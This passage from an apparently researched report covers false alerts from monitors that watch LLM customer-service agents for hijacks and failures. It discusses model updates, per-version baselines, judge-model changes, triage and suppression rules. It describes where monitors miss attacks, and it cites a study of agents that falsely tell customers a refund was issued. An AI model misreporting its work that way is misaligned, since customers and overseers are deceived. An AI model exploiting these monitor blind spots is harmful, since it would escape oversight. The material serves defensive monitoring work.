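Sanna attributes the failure mainly to timing. Half of the ten timing features varied strongly between models, while none of the 15 features describing the sequence of steps did. However, the models ran on different companies' servers, so some of the timing differences may come from hardware or network delays. Some stable features may also be of little use. For example, the number of dependencies between steps did not vary at all between models, which suggests it was the same in every trace, harmless or not.

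*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) got the opposite result. The system adds fake tools to an agent's tool list, with names such as `export_all_user_data`, and treats any call to one as a sign that the agent has been hijacked. Rassul and Rashid used those calls as labels to train a random forest on 30 features, such as the number of calls, the types of tools and whether the agent gathered data before writing anything. They trained the forest on runs of GPT models and tested it on runs of Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, where it raised no false alerts and had an F1 score of 0.990.

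The difference may arise because the features Rassul and Rashid describe concern what the agent does with its tools, not how fast it works or how it phrases things. A new model probably changes an agent's pace more than it changes whether a harmless task involves reading data before sending it somewhere.

But if the features count calls to the fake tools, the classifier may have transferred only because it learned that such a call means a hijack, a rule that works for every model. In that case, the successful transfer would not be evidence, as Rassul and Rashid take it to be, that the classifier learned more than the source of its labels. They did not remove features one by one to find out which ones mattered.

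The study also does not report how many harmless Llama and DeepSeek runs it tested. In the ordinary held-out test, the classifier flagged none of 525 harmless samples, but its true FPR could still be as high as about 0.6%. Neither this study nor Sanna's tested a one-class detector.

No published study seems to have measured a monitor's false-positive rate on the same agent before and after a model update. A targeted search of preprints found none, although companies may have such figures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) comes closest, but it changed a sampling setting, not the model. Its one-class detector compares the model's internal activations with those from successful runs to find runs in which the agent quietly fails.

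They built the baseline from a small Llama model that always chose the likeliest next word, then ran the same airline customer-service tasks at a temperature of 0.7:

| Agent's setting | Baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.818 |
| Temperature 0.7 | Original | 0.793 |
| Temperature 0.7 | Rebuilt | 0.814 |

The old baseline did slightly worse, and rebuilding it recovered most of the loss. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 41 of the 150 new runs were successful. False alerts can also rise sharply even if AUROC falls only slightly. In the shop's example, false alerts rose nearly fiftyfold while the AUROC stayed the same.

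A detector can also become less accurate when the agent talks to a different model. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, GPT-4o played the customer. When they replaced it with an open model, the AUROC of a detector that reads the agent's text fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the detector based on activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A shop whose customers start using AI assistants to write their complaints might have a similar problem.

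### Version labels and replays

The easiest precaution is to log the model's version and sampling settings with every session, along with a hash of the system prompt and tool descriptions. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and editing the text almost always changes the code. An analyst can use these records to quickly check whether a burst of alerts began with a new version, but they don't show changes the provider makes without announcing them.

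The shop can look for those by keeping a fixed set of tasks and running them regularly against a test copy of its tools. Chishti and colleagues propose grouping such tests by the kind of risk they cover, setting a limit for each group, and holding back an update that breaks any limit. A single average could hide a serious failure in one group. Their example limits concern the model's output, such as valid formatting, but the shop could add one for false alerts. It would run the current monitor on the traces from each version of the agent and count the harmless ones flagged. This would provide the missing measurement of the FPR before and after an update, at least for the tasks in the set, without requiring any attacks.

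Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest a simple way to compare two versions: calculate the share of requests for which the outcome differs, such as whether the system answers or passes the case to a person. Their proposal is conceptual, and chance complicates it. Suppose the old agent checks the refund policy in 80% of runs of some task. Two runs of that same version then disagree with probability

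2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

If the new version checks the policy in 95% of runs, an old run and a new run disagree with probability

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 23%

The agent's behaviour has changed, but a run of the old version and a run of the new one give different results less often than two runs of the old version do. Running each task many times with each version and comparing the rates, 80% and 95%, avoids this problem. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size requires about 70 runs of each version, which makes frequent replays expensive for an agent with many kinds of task.

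### A baseline for each version

During a gradual rollout, the shop may run both versions at once. Suppose half its sessions use the old version and average 6 calls, and half use the new version and average 9, each with a standard deviation of 2. A shared baseline has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is 15 calls. This threshold produces few false alerts, but the monitor catches only 31% of hijacks that add eight calls to an old-version session. With separate thresholds of 12 calls for the old version and 15 for the new, it catches 84% under each version.

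A supervised detector may have less need to treat each model separately. Sanna trained one detector on traces from all six models and reached an accuracy of 89.8%. Adding the model's identity as a feature raised this to 90.6%, a difference of about two traces in a test set of roughly 240, so most of the improvement over the single-model detectors came from training on examples from every model. Sanna recommends collecting at least 100 traces before deploying a new model, and retraining the detector every quarter or as soon as there is a major update.

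A new version of an agent has no past runs to use as a baseline. Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector needed only a few successful runs to rank sessions well. Its AUROC was 0.842 with 21 runs in the baseline and still above 0.81 with five. Setting a threshold takes many more sessions than ranking does.

The shop can collect calibration sessions from the new version in a trial that serves it to 5% of customers. At 1,000 sessions a day, the trial would produce 50 new-version sessions daily. The shop would have the 200 calibration sessions from the earlier example after four days, but it would need 25 days to collect the 1,249 required for an FPR of 0.08%. With the update in the worked example, the trial would cause about three false alerts a day, compared with 67 for a full switch. The shop has to maintain two versions of its agent during the trial, and it cannot hold one if the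 provider changes the model without notice.

### Suspending the agent until it has a new baseline

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose something stricter. Their July 2026 framework is for financial institutions, and it would stop an agent whenever its model's version changes:

1. Suspend the agent and mark it as awaiting revalidation.
2. Discard the old baseline and clear the store of recent sessions.
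3. Run a new set of tests, build a new baseline from them and recalculate the threshold.
4. Let the agent resume work only after it has passed.

Agents at the two highest of the three risk levels get no exceptions. For agents at the top level, the institution would ask the provider for the current version every hour, build the baseline from at least 500 runs and have people check at least 10% of those runs. Checking 50 runs at 12 an hour would take about four hours. Changing the prompt would also suspend the agent, because the prompt's hash would no longer match the registered one, so correcting a spelling mistake could stop the agent's work.

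Suspending the agent after an update prevents many false alerts from the old baseline, but it leaves the shop without an agent for a while. If many agents use the same model, they all stop at once. A suspended agent also has no real customers, so the new baseline has to come from test tasks, which may not resemble its usual work. And a change that doesn't alter the version label would not trigger the suspension. The shop could choose a milder rule that lets the agent keep answering questions after an update but requires a person to approve each refund.

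The evidence for the proposal is a simulation with 17 invented agents and artificial data. It did not include a model update, and its monitor compares the text of an agent's reasoning, not its tool calls. However, it does show a mistake in setting the alert threshold that could affect any rebuilt baseline. The monitor compares the average of 500 baseline runs with the average of the latest 100. Splitting the 500 runs in half and comparing the halves sets the threshold too low, because an average of 250 runs varies less than an average of 100. In the simulation, this threshold flagged unchanged top-level agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When Narayanan and Nagaraj drew samples of 500 and 100 to set the threshold, all ten unchanged agents stayed below it.

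### When the judge's model changes

A judge monitor runs on its own language model, so its alert rate can change even when the agent's behaviour does not. The shop might upgrade the judge to save money, or the provider might change the model without notice.

In the AlignmentCheck tests by Abbasi and colleagues, switching the judge from Llama to Claude lowered the false positive rate on AgentDojo but raised it on AgentDrift. Llama and Claude come from different companies, so switching between two versions of the same model may change the rate less.

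A threshold can also no longer suit the score after such a change. With the Llama judge, Abbasi and colleagues scored each trace by the highest probability of misalignment the judge gave to any step. With Claude, they used the number of flagged steps. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense for a probability, but applied to a count, it flags every trace with at least one flagged step.

In the worst case, the new judge flags almost everything. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B whether runs had succeeded, using a different prompt from AlignmentCheck's, and it classified 99% of them as failures. Of the 660 runs, 64 had succeeded, so it must have misclassified more than 80% of the successful ones.

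Testing a new judge is easier than testing a new agent, because the judge can read stored traces without rerunning the agent. The shop could give the old and new judges the same 1,000 harmless sessions, plus some staged hijacks, and compare their alerts before switching. Each judge should read some traces twice, since its verdicts may also vary by chance.

The same test works for the smaller models that turn text into numbers in monitors such as Praetor. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend keeping such a model at one version. If the shop updates the agent and the judge on the same day but keeps the old judge, it can still separate the two effects by running both judges on traces from before and after the update.

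## Finding the cause of a false alert and correcting it

An analyst usually can't tell what caused a false alert from that alert alone. For example, a refund session with nine tool calls may have scored high because of a new model, a slow database or a customer with two complaints. Causes are easier to identify by comparing many alerts, because each cause affects different sessions and starts at a different time.

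When alerts suddenly rise, the shop can take these steps:

1. Divide the alerts by the number of sessions, to check that the alert rate rose and not only the traffic.
2. Run the current monitor on stored sessions from before the rise. If it flags more of them than it did then, the monitor itself has changed, perhaps through a new threshold.
3. Compare the start of the rise with the log of changes to tools, prompts, models and prices.
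4. Split the alert rate by tool, task, agent and model version.
5. Replay a fixed set of harmless tasks with and without each suspected change. If the change makes no difference, the cause probably lies in customers' requests, live data or an outage.
6. Have people label a random sample of the alerts. A few of these labels should come on the first day, because the rise may come from real attacks.

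### A new tool and a new model in one week

In a hypothetical week, the shop's developers give the agent a new tool on Wednesday, `check_photo`, which examines a customer's picture of a damaged item. On Friday they move a randomly chosen half of all sessions to a new model.

| Day | Sessions | Alerts | Alert rate | Logged event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% | |
| Tuesday | 1,400 | 91 | 6.5% | One-day sale |
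| Wednesday | 1,000 | 118 | 11.8% | `check_photo` goes live |
| Thursday | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% | |
| Friday | 1,000 | 166 | 16.6% | New model for half the sessions |
| Saturday | 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% | |
| Sunday | 1,000 | 171 | 17.1% | |

Extra traffic explains Tuesday's 26 extra alerts but not Wednesday's alert rate. If sessions are independent, chance alone would keep the rate on a day with 1,000 sessions between about 5% and 8%. Real daily rates vary more, so the shop should also compare Wednesday's rate with those of the past month. The monitor still raises the same number of alerts on stored sessions from the week before, so it has not changed.

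Both rises begin on the day of a logged change, but a change log is often incomplete. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed an analyst whose team saw a flood of unusual network traffic. The networking team, which sat next to them, knew nothing about it because somebody had installed a new security tool without telling either team.

Timing also cannot show whether the new tool still causes alerts after Friday, or whether the new model has taken over as the main cause. For that, the shop splits the 3,000 sessions from Friday to Sunday:

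| Model | Used `check_photo` | Sessions | Alerts | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | 1,350 | 88 | 6.5% |
| Old | Yes | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| New | No | 1,200 | 144 | 12% |
| New | Yes | 300 | 180 | 60% |

The alert rate in the first row matches Monday's, so nothing else seems to have changed. Sessions that use the photo tool have a very high alert rate under both models. These sessions are all complaints about damage, which might have scored high even without the tool, but a week earlier the monitor flagged only 7% of such complaints. The new model nearly doubles the alert rate in sessions without the tool, and it also calls the tool in 20% of its sessions, compared with 10% for the old model.

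At Monday's rate, these three days would have produced 195 alerts instead of 502, a difference of 307. The tool alone would have added about 160 alerts, for a total of about 355, and the new model alone would have added about 83, for a total of about 278. The remaining 64 extra alerts occur only with both changes, and they come mainly from the additional photo checks that only the new model makes.

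A shop that splits its alerts into groups in many ways will find some groups that look unusual by chance, so replaying tasks is a useful check on the groups that stand out. Suppose the shop runs the same 200 harmless tasks in a test copy of its system with each combination of model and tools. With the old model, the monitor raises 10 alerts without the photo tool and 21 with it. With the new model, it raises 21 without the tool and 41 with it. Because the tasks are the same each time, differences in customers' requests cannot explain the differences in alerts. Replays can separate the effects of the two changes even if both went live in the same hour, when the timeline could not.

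Rolling back the new model would leave the alert rate near 12%, and moving every session to it would raise the rate to about 22%. The shop instead needs to add photo sessions to its baseline and set a separate threshold for the new model. The new model produces 200 calibration sessions in less than half a day, but people checking 12 an hour need almost 17 hours to confirm that the sessions are harmless.

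In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) fitted a one-class detector to healthy runs of a Qwen model and then used it on a Llama model with the same tasks and tools. The detector raised alarms on 75% of the Llama model's healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Refitting the detector on the Llama model's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. An update within one company's models might degrade the detector less.

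### Labelling a random sample

None of these steps shows whether the extra alerts concern real harm. The shop therefore draws 100 of the 502 alerts at random. Picking the highest scores or the newest alerts would give a biased answer. Suppose reviewers label 10 of the 100 harmful. With p the share found, n the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval for the true share is

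(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The estimated share of real cases is 5.5% to 17.4%, or between about 28 and 88 of the 502 alerts. The monitor normally catches 48 real cases in three days, so the sample shows no sign of more attacks, though it cannot rule out an increase of 80%. Reading the 100 sampled sessions takes a little over eight hours.

The interval accounts for chance in which alerts were sampled, but not for reviewers' mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases each from the analysts' own security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The analysts had about five minutes per case, the same pace as the 12 an hour assumed for the shop. They classified 60 of 72 cases correctly. They judged false alarms 46 times and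 wrongly called the alarm real 5 times. At that rate, the shop's reviewers would label about 11 of 100 alerts harmful even if all were harmless. A second person should therefore read the 10 alerts labelled harmful, which takes less than an hour.

The analysts were much worse at giving reasons. Only 22 of the 72 answers combined a correct decision with a correct explanation. In one case, where a firewall rule allowed certain traffic from developers, eleven analysts recognised the false alarm but only one explained it properly. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. The study covers one security operations centre and no AI agents, but it is a reason to ask reviewers only whether a session was harmful and to use the splits and replays to find the cause.

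### Signatures, tests and remedies

| Cause | Signature in the log | Test that separates it | Remedy | Cost in missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm | Steady alert rate, close to the FPR found in testing | Compare the labelled sample with the precision expected from recall, FPR and prevalence | Raise the threshold or add a second check | Harm that scores just below the new threshold, or that the second check clears |
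| Legitimate but unusual work | Scattered alerts on large or rare requests, with accurate scores | Show reviewers the user's request and contacts, and see whether the alerts clear | Give the monitor that context | Harm that a trusted user requests |
| Unrepresentative baseline | High rate from the first day for one agent or task, or in one season | Compare the mix of tasks in the baseline with live sessions | Add the missing sessions or split the baseline | Attacks among the added sessions, which become normal |
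| Overfitting | High rate from the first day across most tasks | Score unused sessions from the same weeks as the training log | Use fewer features or shorter patterns, and recalibrate | Attacks visible only in the discarded detail |
| Changed tools, tasks or data | Rise in the sessions a change affects, under every model version | Replay with the old model, with and without the change | Map renamed tools and update the baseline | Attacks during the update period, which become normal |
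| Changed model or instructions | Rise only in sessions with the new version | Replay the same tasks with both versions | Keep a baseline and threshold for each version | Small hijacks that fit within a looser threshold |

The rows are not exclusive. Rare harm explains why most alerts are false, while the other causes explain which harmless sessions the monitor flags.

Other pairs of causes overlap because they describe the same problem in two ways. The shop's quarterly export is unusual work, and it is also missing from the four-week baseline. If the shop blames the baseline and adds the export to it, the monitor may also accept the theft of an order list. If the shop treats the export as unusual work and checks who asked for it, a theft still stands out. Similarly, the detector with 30 features and 100 training sessions can be described as having too many features or too few sessions.

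A fixed check can detect some kinds of harm without a baseline. Dubey's agents had to report totals, so one check recalculated each total from the tool results and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failed runs and flagged none of the 63 healthy ones, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63. On 120 later runs, the checks caught 93% of failed runs and flagged none of the 64 healthy ones. These failures were failed tasks, not hijacks, and the checks require somebody to know in advance what a correct run must contain.

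### Setting the threshold by reading time

So far the threshold has determined how many alerts people must read. A review budget reverses this. If the shop's analysts have four hours a day, they can read 48 of 1,000 sessions, so the monitor sends them the 48 with the highest scores. With b the share of sessions reviewed, π the prevalence and r the recall that results,

precision = πr / b

If 2% of sessions are harmful and the monitor flags 4.8% of all sessions, precision cannot exceed 42%, even with a perfect detector, because only 20 of the 48 sessions flagged per 1,000 can be harmful.

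Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested review budgets on agents that falsely report success. An airline agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains none. Advani trained a supervised detector on word patterns in customer-service traces and ranked new traces by its score:

| Share of traces reviewed | False successes found | Precision |
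|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

For the 10% budget, the 95% intervals are 63% to 80% for the share of cases found and 40% to 60% for precision. Doubling the budget to 20% finds another 17% of the cases, but only about one in eight of the additional traces is a false success. An organisation deciding whether to hire another reviewer should look at the yield from those additional traces.

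The formula also gives a prevalence of about 7% in the test. At the shop's prevalence of 2%, reviewing the top 10% could not give a precision above 20%. Detectors are also less accurate when moved to another field. Advani trained detectors on airline traces and tested them on retail ones, and the reverse, and their AUROCs were about 0.7. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new field, a simpler detector reached 0.79 to 0.83, so the labels from a random sample can also help repair the detector.

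Advani reports that the best judge monitor found only 13% of false successes at the same 10% budget. This figure exaggerates the gap between the judge and the trained detector. The judge's results imply that about 45% of its test traces were false successes, so even a perfect ranking would place only about 22% of them in the top 10%. The AUROCs, 0.640 for the judge and about 0.83 for the trained detector, are a fairer comparison and still indicate that the judge did worse.

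If the monitor always sends 48 sessions for review, the shop can miss a rise in high-scoring sessions. The queue is the same length on Monday and Friday, but on Friday photo sessions may take the places of hijacks. The shop should keep counting how many sessions exceed the old threshold, even if nobody reads them all. It could also reserve a few of the 48 places for sessions chosen at random.

### Auditing alarms with known safe traces

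Reviewers can also rank the alerts to find and remove the false ones sooner. Yan, Gao and colleagues propose a method for this in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) that needs only a small set of traces known to be safe. They tested it on alerts from three supervised detectors (AgentDoG, Granite Guardian and StepGuard) in four combinations of detector and benchmark. The share of alerts that were false ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the combinations, and 239 of the 510 alerts were false in total.

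In a larger test on another benchmark, 638 of 4,054 alarms (16%) were false. These shares are not false positive rates and would probably be far higher where harm is rare.

The monitors' risk scores did not help separate true alarms from false ones. The 20% of alarms scored as least risky included 50 false ones, and a random 20% would have included about 49. Raising the threshold would therefore have removed true and false alarms at almost the same rate.

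Yan and colleagues start with 40 verified-safe traces for each combination, all of which the monitor had passed, and a larger set of unlabelled alarms. This is positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model learns from examples of one class and a mixture of both. The difficulty is that the known safe traces are ones the monitor accepted, while the false alarms are safe traces it rejected. A model that treats every alarm as unsafe would simply learn to copy the monitor. The method deals with this in four steps:

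1. It shifts the numerical representations of the safe traces towards the boundary between passed traces and alarms, so that they resemble false alarms more closely.
2. It trains a ranking model to score safe traces above alarms, but with less pressure on alarms that look safe.
3. It trains three such models from different random starting points, takes the median rank of each alarm, and trains one final model that also follows this shared order.
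4. It adjusts the order according to how well groups of safe traces support each alarm and how the alarms relate to one another.

Reviewers then read from the top, where the likeliest false alarms are. These are the false alarms found among the 510, averaged over three runs for the new method and for PULDA, the strongest earlier method of this kind:

| Alarms read | Random order (expected) | PULDA | New method |
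|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (5%) | 13 | 17 | 23 |
| 52 (10%) | 24 | 31 | 37 |
| 104 (20%) | 49 | 53 | 65 |

The advantage is largest at the top of the list, and the AUROC over the whole list is only 0.617. In the larger test, the top 5% held about 200 alarms, of which 94 were false, compared with 66 for PULDA. Closing all 200 or so automatically would have discarded over 100 correct warnings. Yan and colleagues propose changing only the order in which people read the alarms, leaving the monitor's decisions in place.

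At the shop, a group of similar false alerts at the top of the list could point to a faulty feature, such as the handling of `check_photo`. Analysts looking for attacks might do better to start at the bottom. The method needs the monitor's internal representation of each trace, which a company may not be able to get if it buys monitoring as a service.

### What repeated false alerts do to analysts

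Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The study describes tedious checking leading to burnout and then to desensitisation, in which people stop responding to alarms. Alerts without a clear explanation made this worse. One analyst said he could not respect an alarm if its maker would not reveal why it had fired.

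Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts used "false positive" mostly for "benign triggers", where the rule works as intended and the activity has a legitimate reason. One interviewee put the share of false positives at 99%. A customer of one security operations center (SOC) sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the SOC could not turn the rule off. The café owner's refund would be a benign trigger too.

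The study opens with the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target. A detection tool found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Distrust of alarms may have contributed, but the case does not prove it. Interviews also cannot measure how many attacks tired analysts miss. The study cites earlier work by Kokulu and colleagues in which staff at security operations centers did not consider false positives a major problem. Different meanings of "false positive" may explain part of the disagreement.

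Yang, Iyer, Wang and their co-workers collected 115 million network alerts from one security operations center over four years. There were 11 known successful attacks in that time, so about ten million alerts for each. The alerts were not all false, because some will have concerned attacks that failed.

Distrust also limits what an organisation can automate. Target's staff had switched off the tool's ability to delete malware automatically, and Alahmadi and colleagues write that most SOCs avoid automatic responses that could disrupt the business. For agents, however, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends that, above a set severity, the system automatically save the agent's state and revoke its credentials within minutes, and that more than one person approve its return. This can stop a hijack early, but a false alert would shut down the shop's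 support agent for every customer, so the shop would need a much stricter threshold for containment than for review.

Explaining alerts better takes relatively little work. The café alert could show that the session had 14 calls, when 6 is normal, and refunded €190, when €30 is normal. An analyst would then know to look for the reason behind the large refund.

### Suppression rules

When the same false alert keeps returning, the quickest remedy is a suppression rule, which stops alerts that match a description. The shop could suppress every alert on a session that uses `check_photo`, which would remove 270 of the 502 alerts from Friday to Sunday. But if 2% of the 450 photo sessions were harmful and the monitor caught 80% of those, the rule would also hide about seven real cases. It would hide alerts on any later hijack that included a photo check, too.

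A suppression rule can also become more dangerous after someone writes it. Suppose the developers later allow `check_photo` to approve refunds. The rule will still match, and no alert will prompt anyone to reconsider the rule. TechTarget's *How to reduce false positive alerts and increase cybersecurity* warns that people make a similar mistake when they assume an alert that was harmless before will be harmless next time.

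Suppressing an alert also removes evidence that could show the suppression was a mistake. The Hacker News (2026), in an article based on Intezer's data, argues that when nobody investigates low-severity alerts, missed threats never surface and faulty rules stay in use. Intezer has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning applies to any alert that nobody reads. If the shop also adds suppressed sessions to a moving baseline, the monitor may learn to treat an attack as normal, and deleting the suppression rule would not bring the alert back.

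Correcting the detector avoids some of this. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, repeats a criticism that sorting alerts with machine learning is an "end of pipe" solution because it leaves the imprecise rules unchanged. At the shop, the direct fix is to adjust the monitor to recognize normal photo sessions, so that it can still flag a session with an unusual refund.

That takes time, and the shop may need a suppression rule until then. A narrow rule would ignore only the part of the score that comes from the unfamiliar tool and still count refunds, recipients and session length. TechTarget suggests setting noisy checks to log without alerting, and testing such changes before they go live. The shop can run the rule on past true alerts and staged hijacks to see which it would hide. It can also give the rule an owner and an expiry date, and cancel it whenever the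 tool changes.

People should still read some suppressed sessions at random. If they read 20 and find no harm, the true share of harmful sessions could still be as high as about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires reading about 300 sessions without finding harm, which takes 25 hours.
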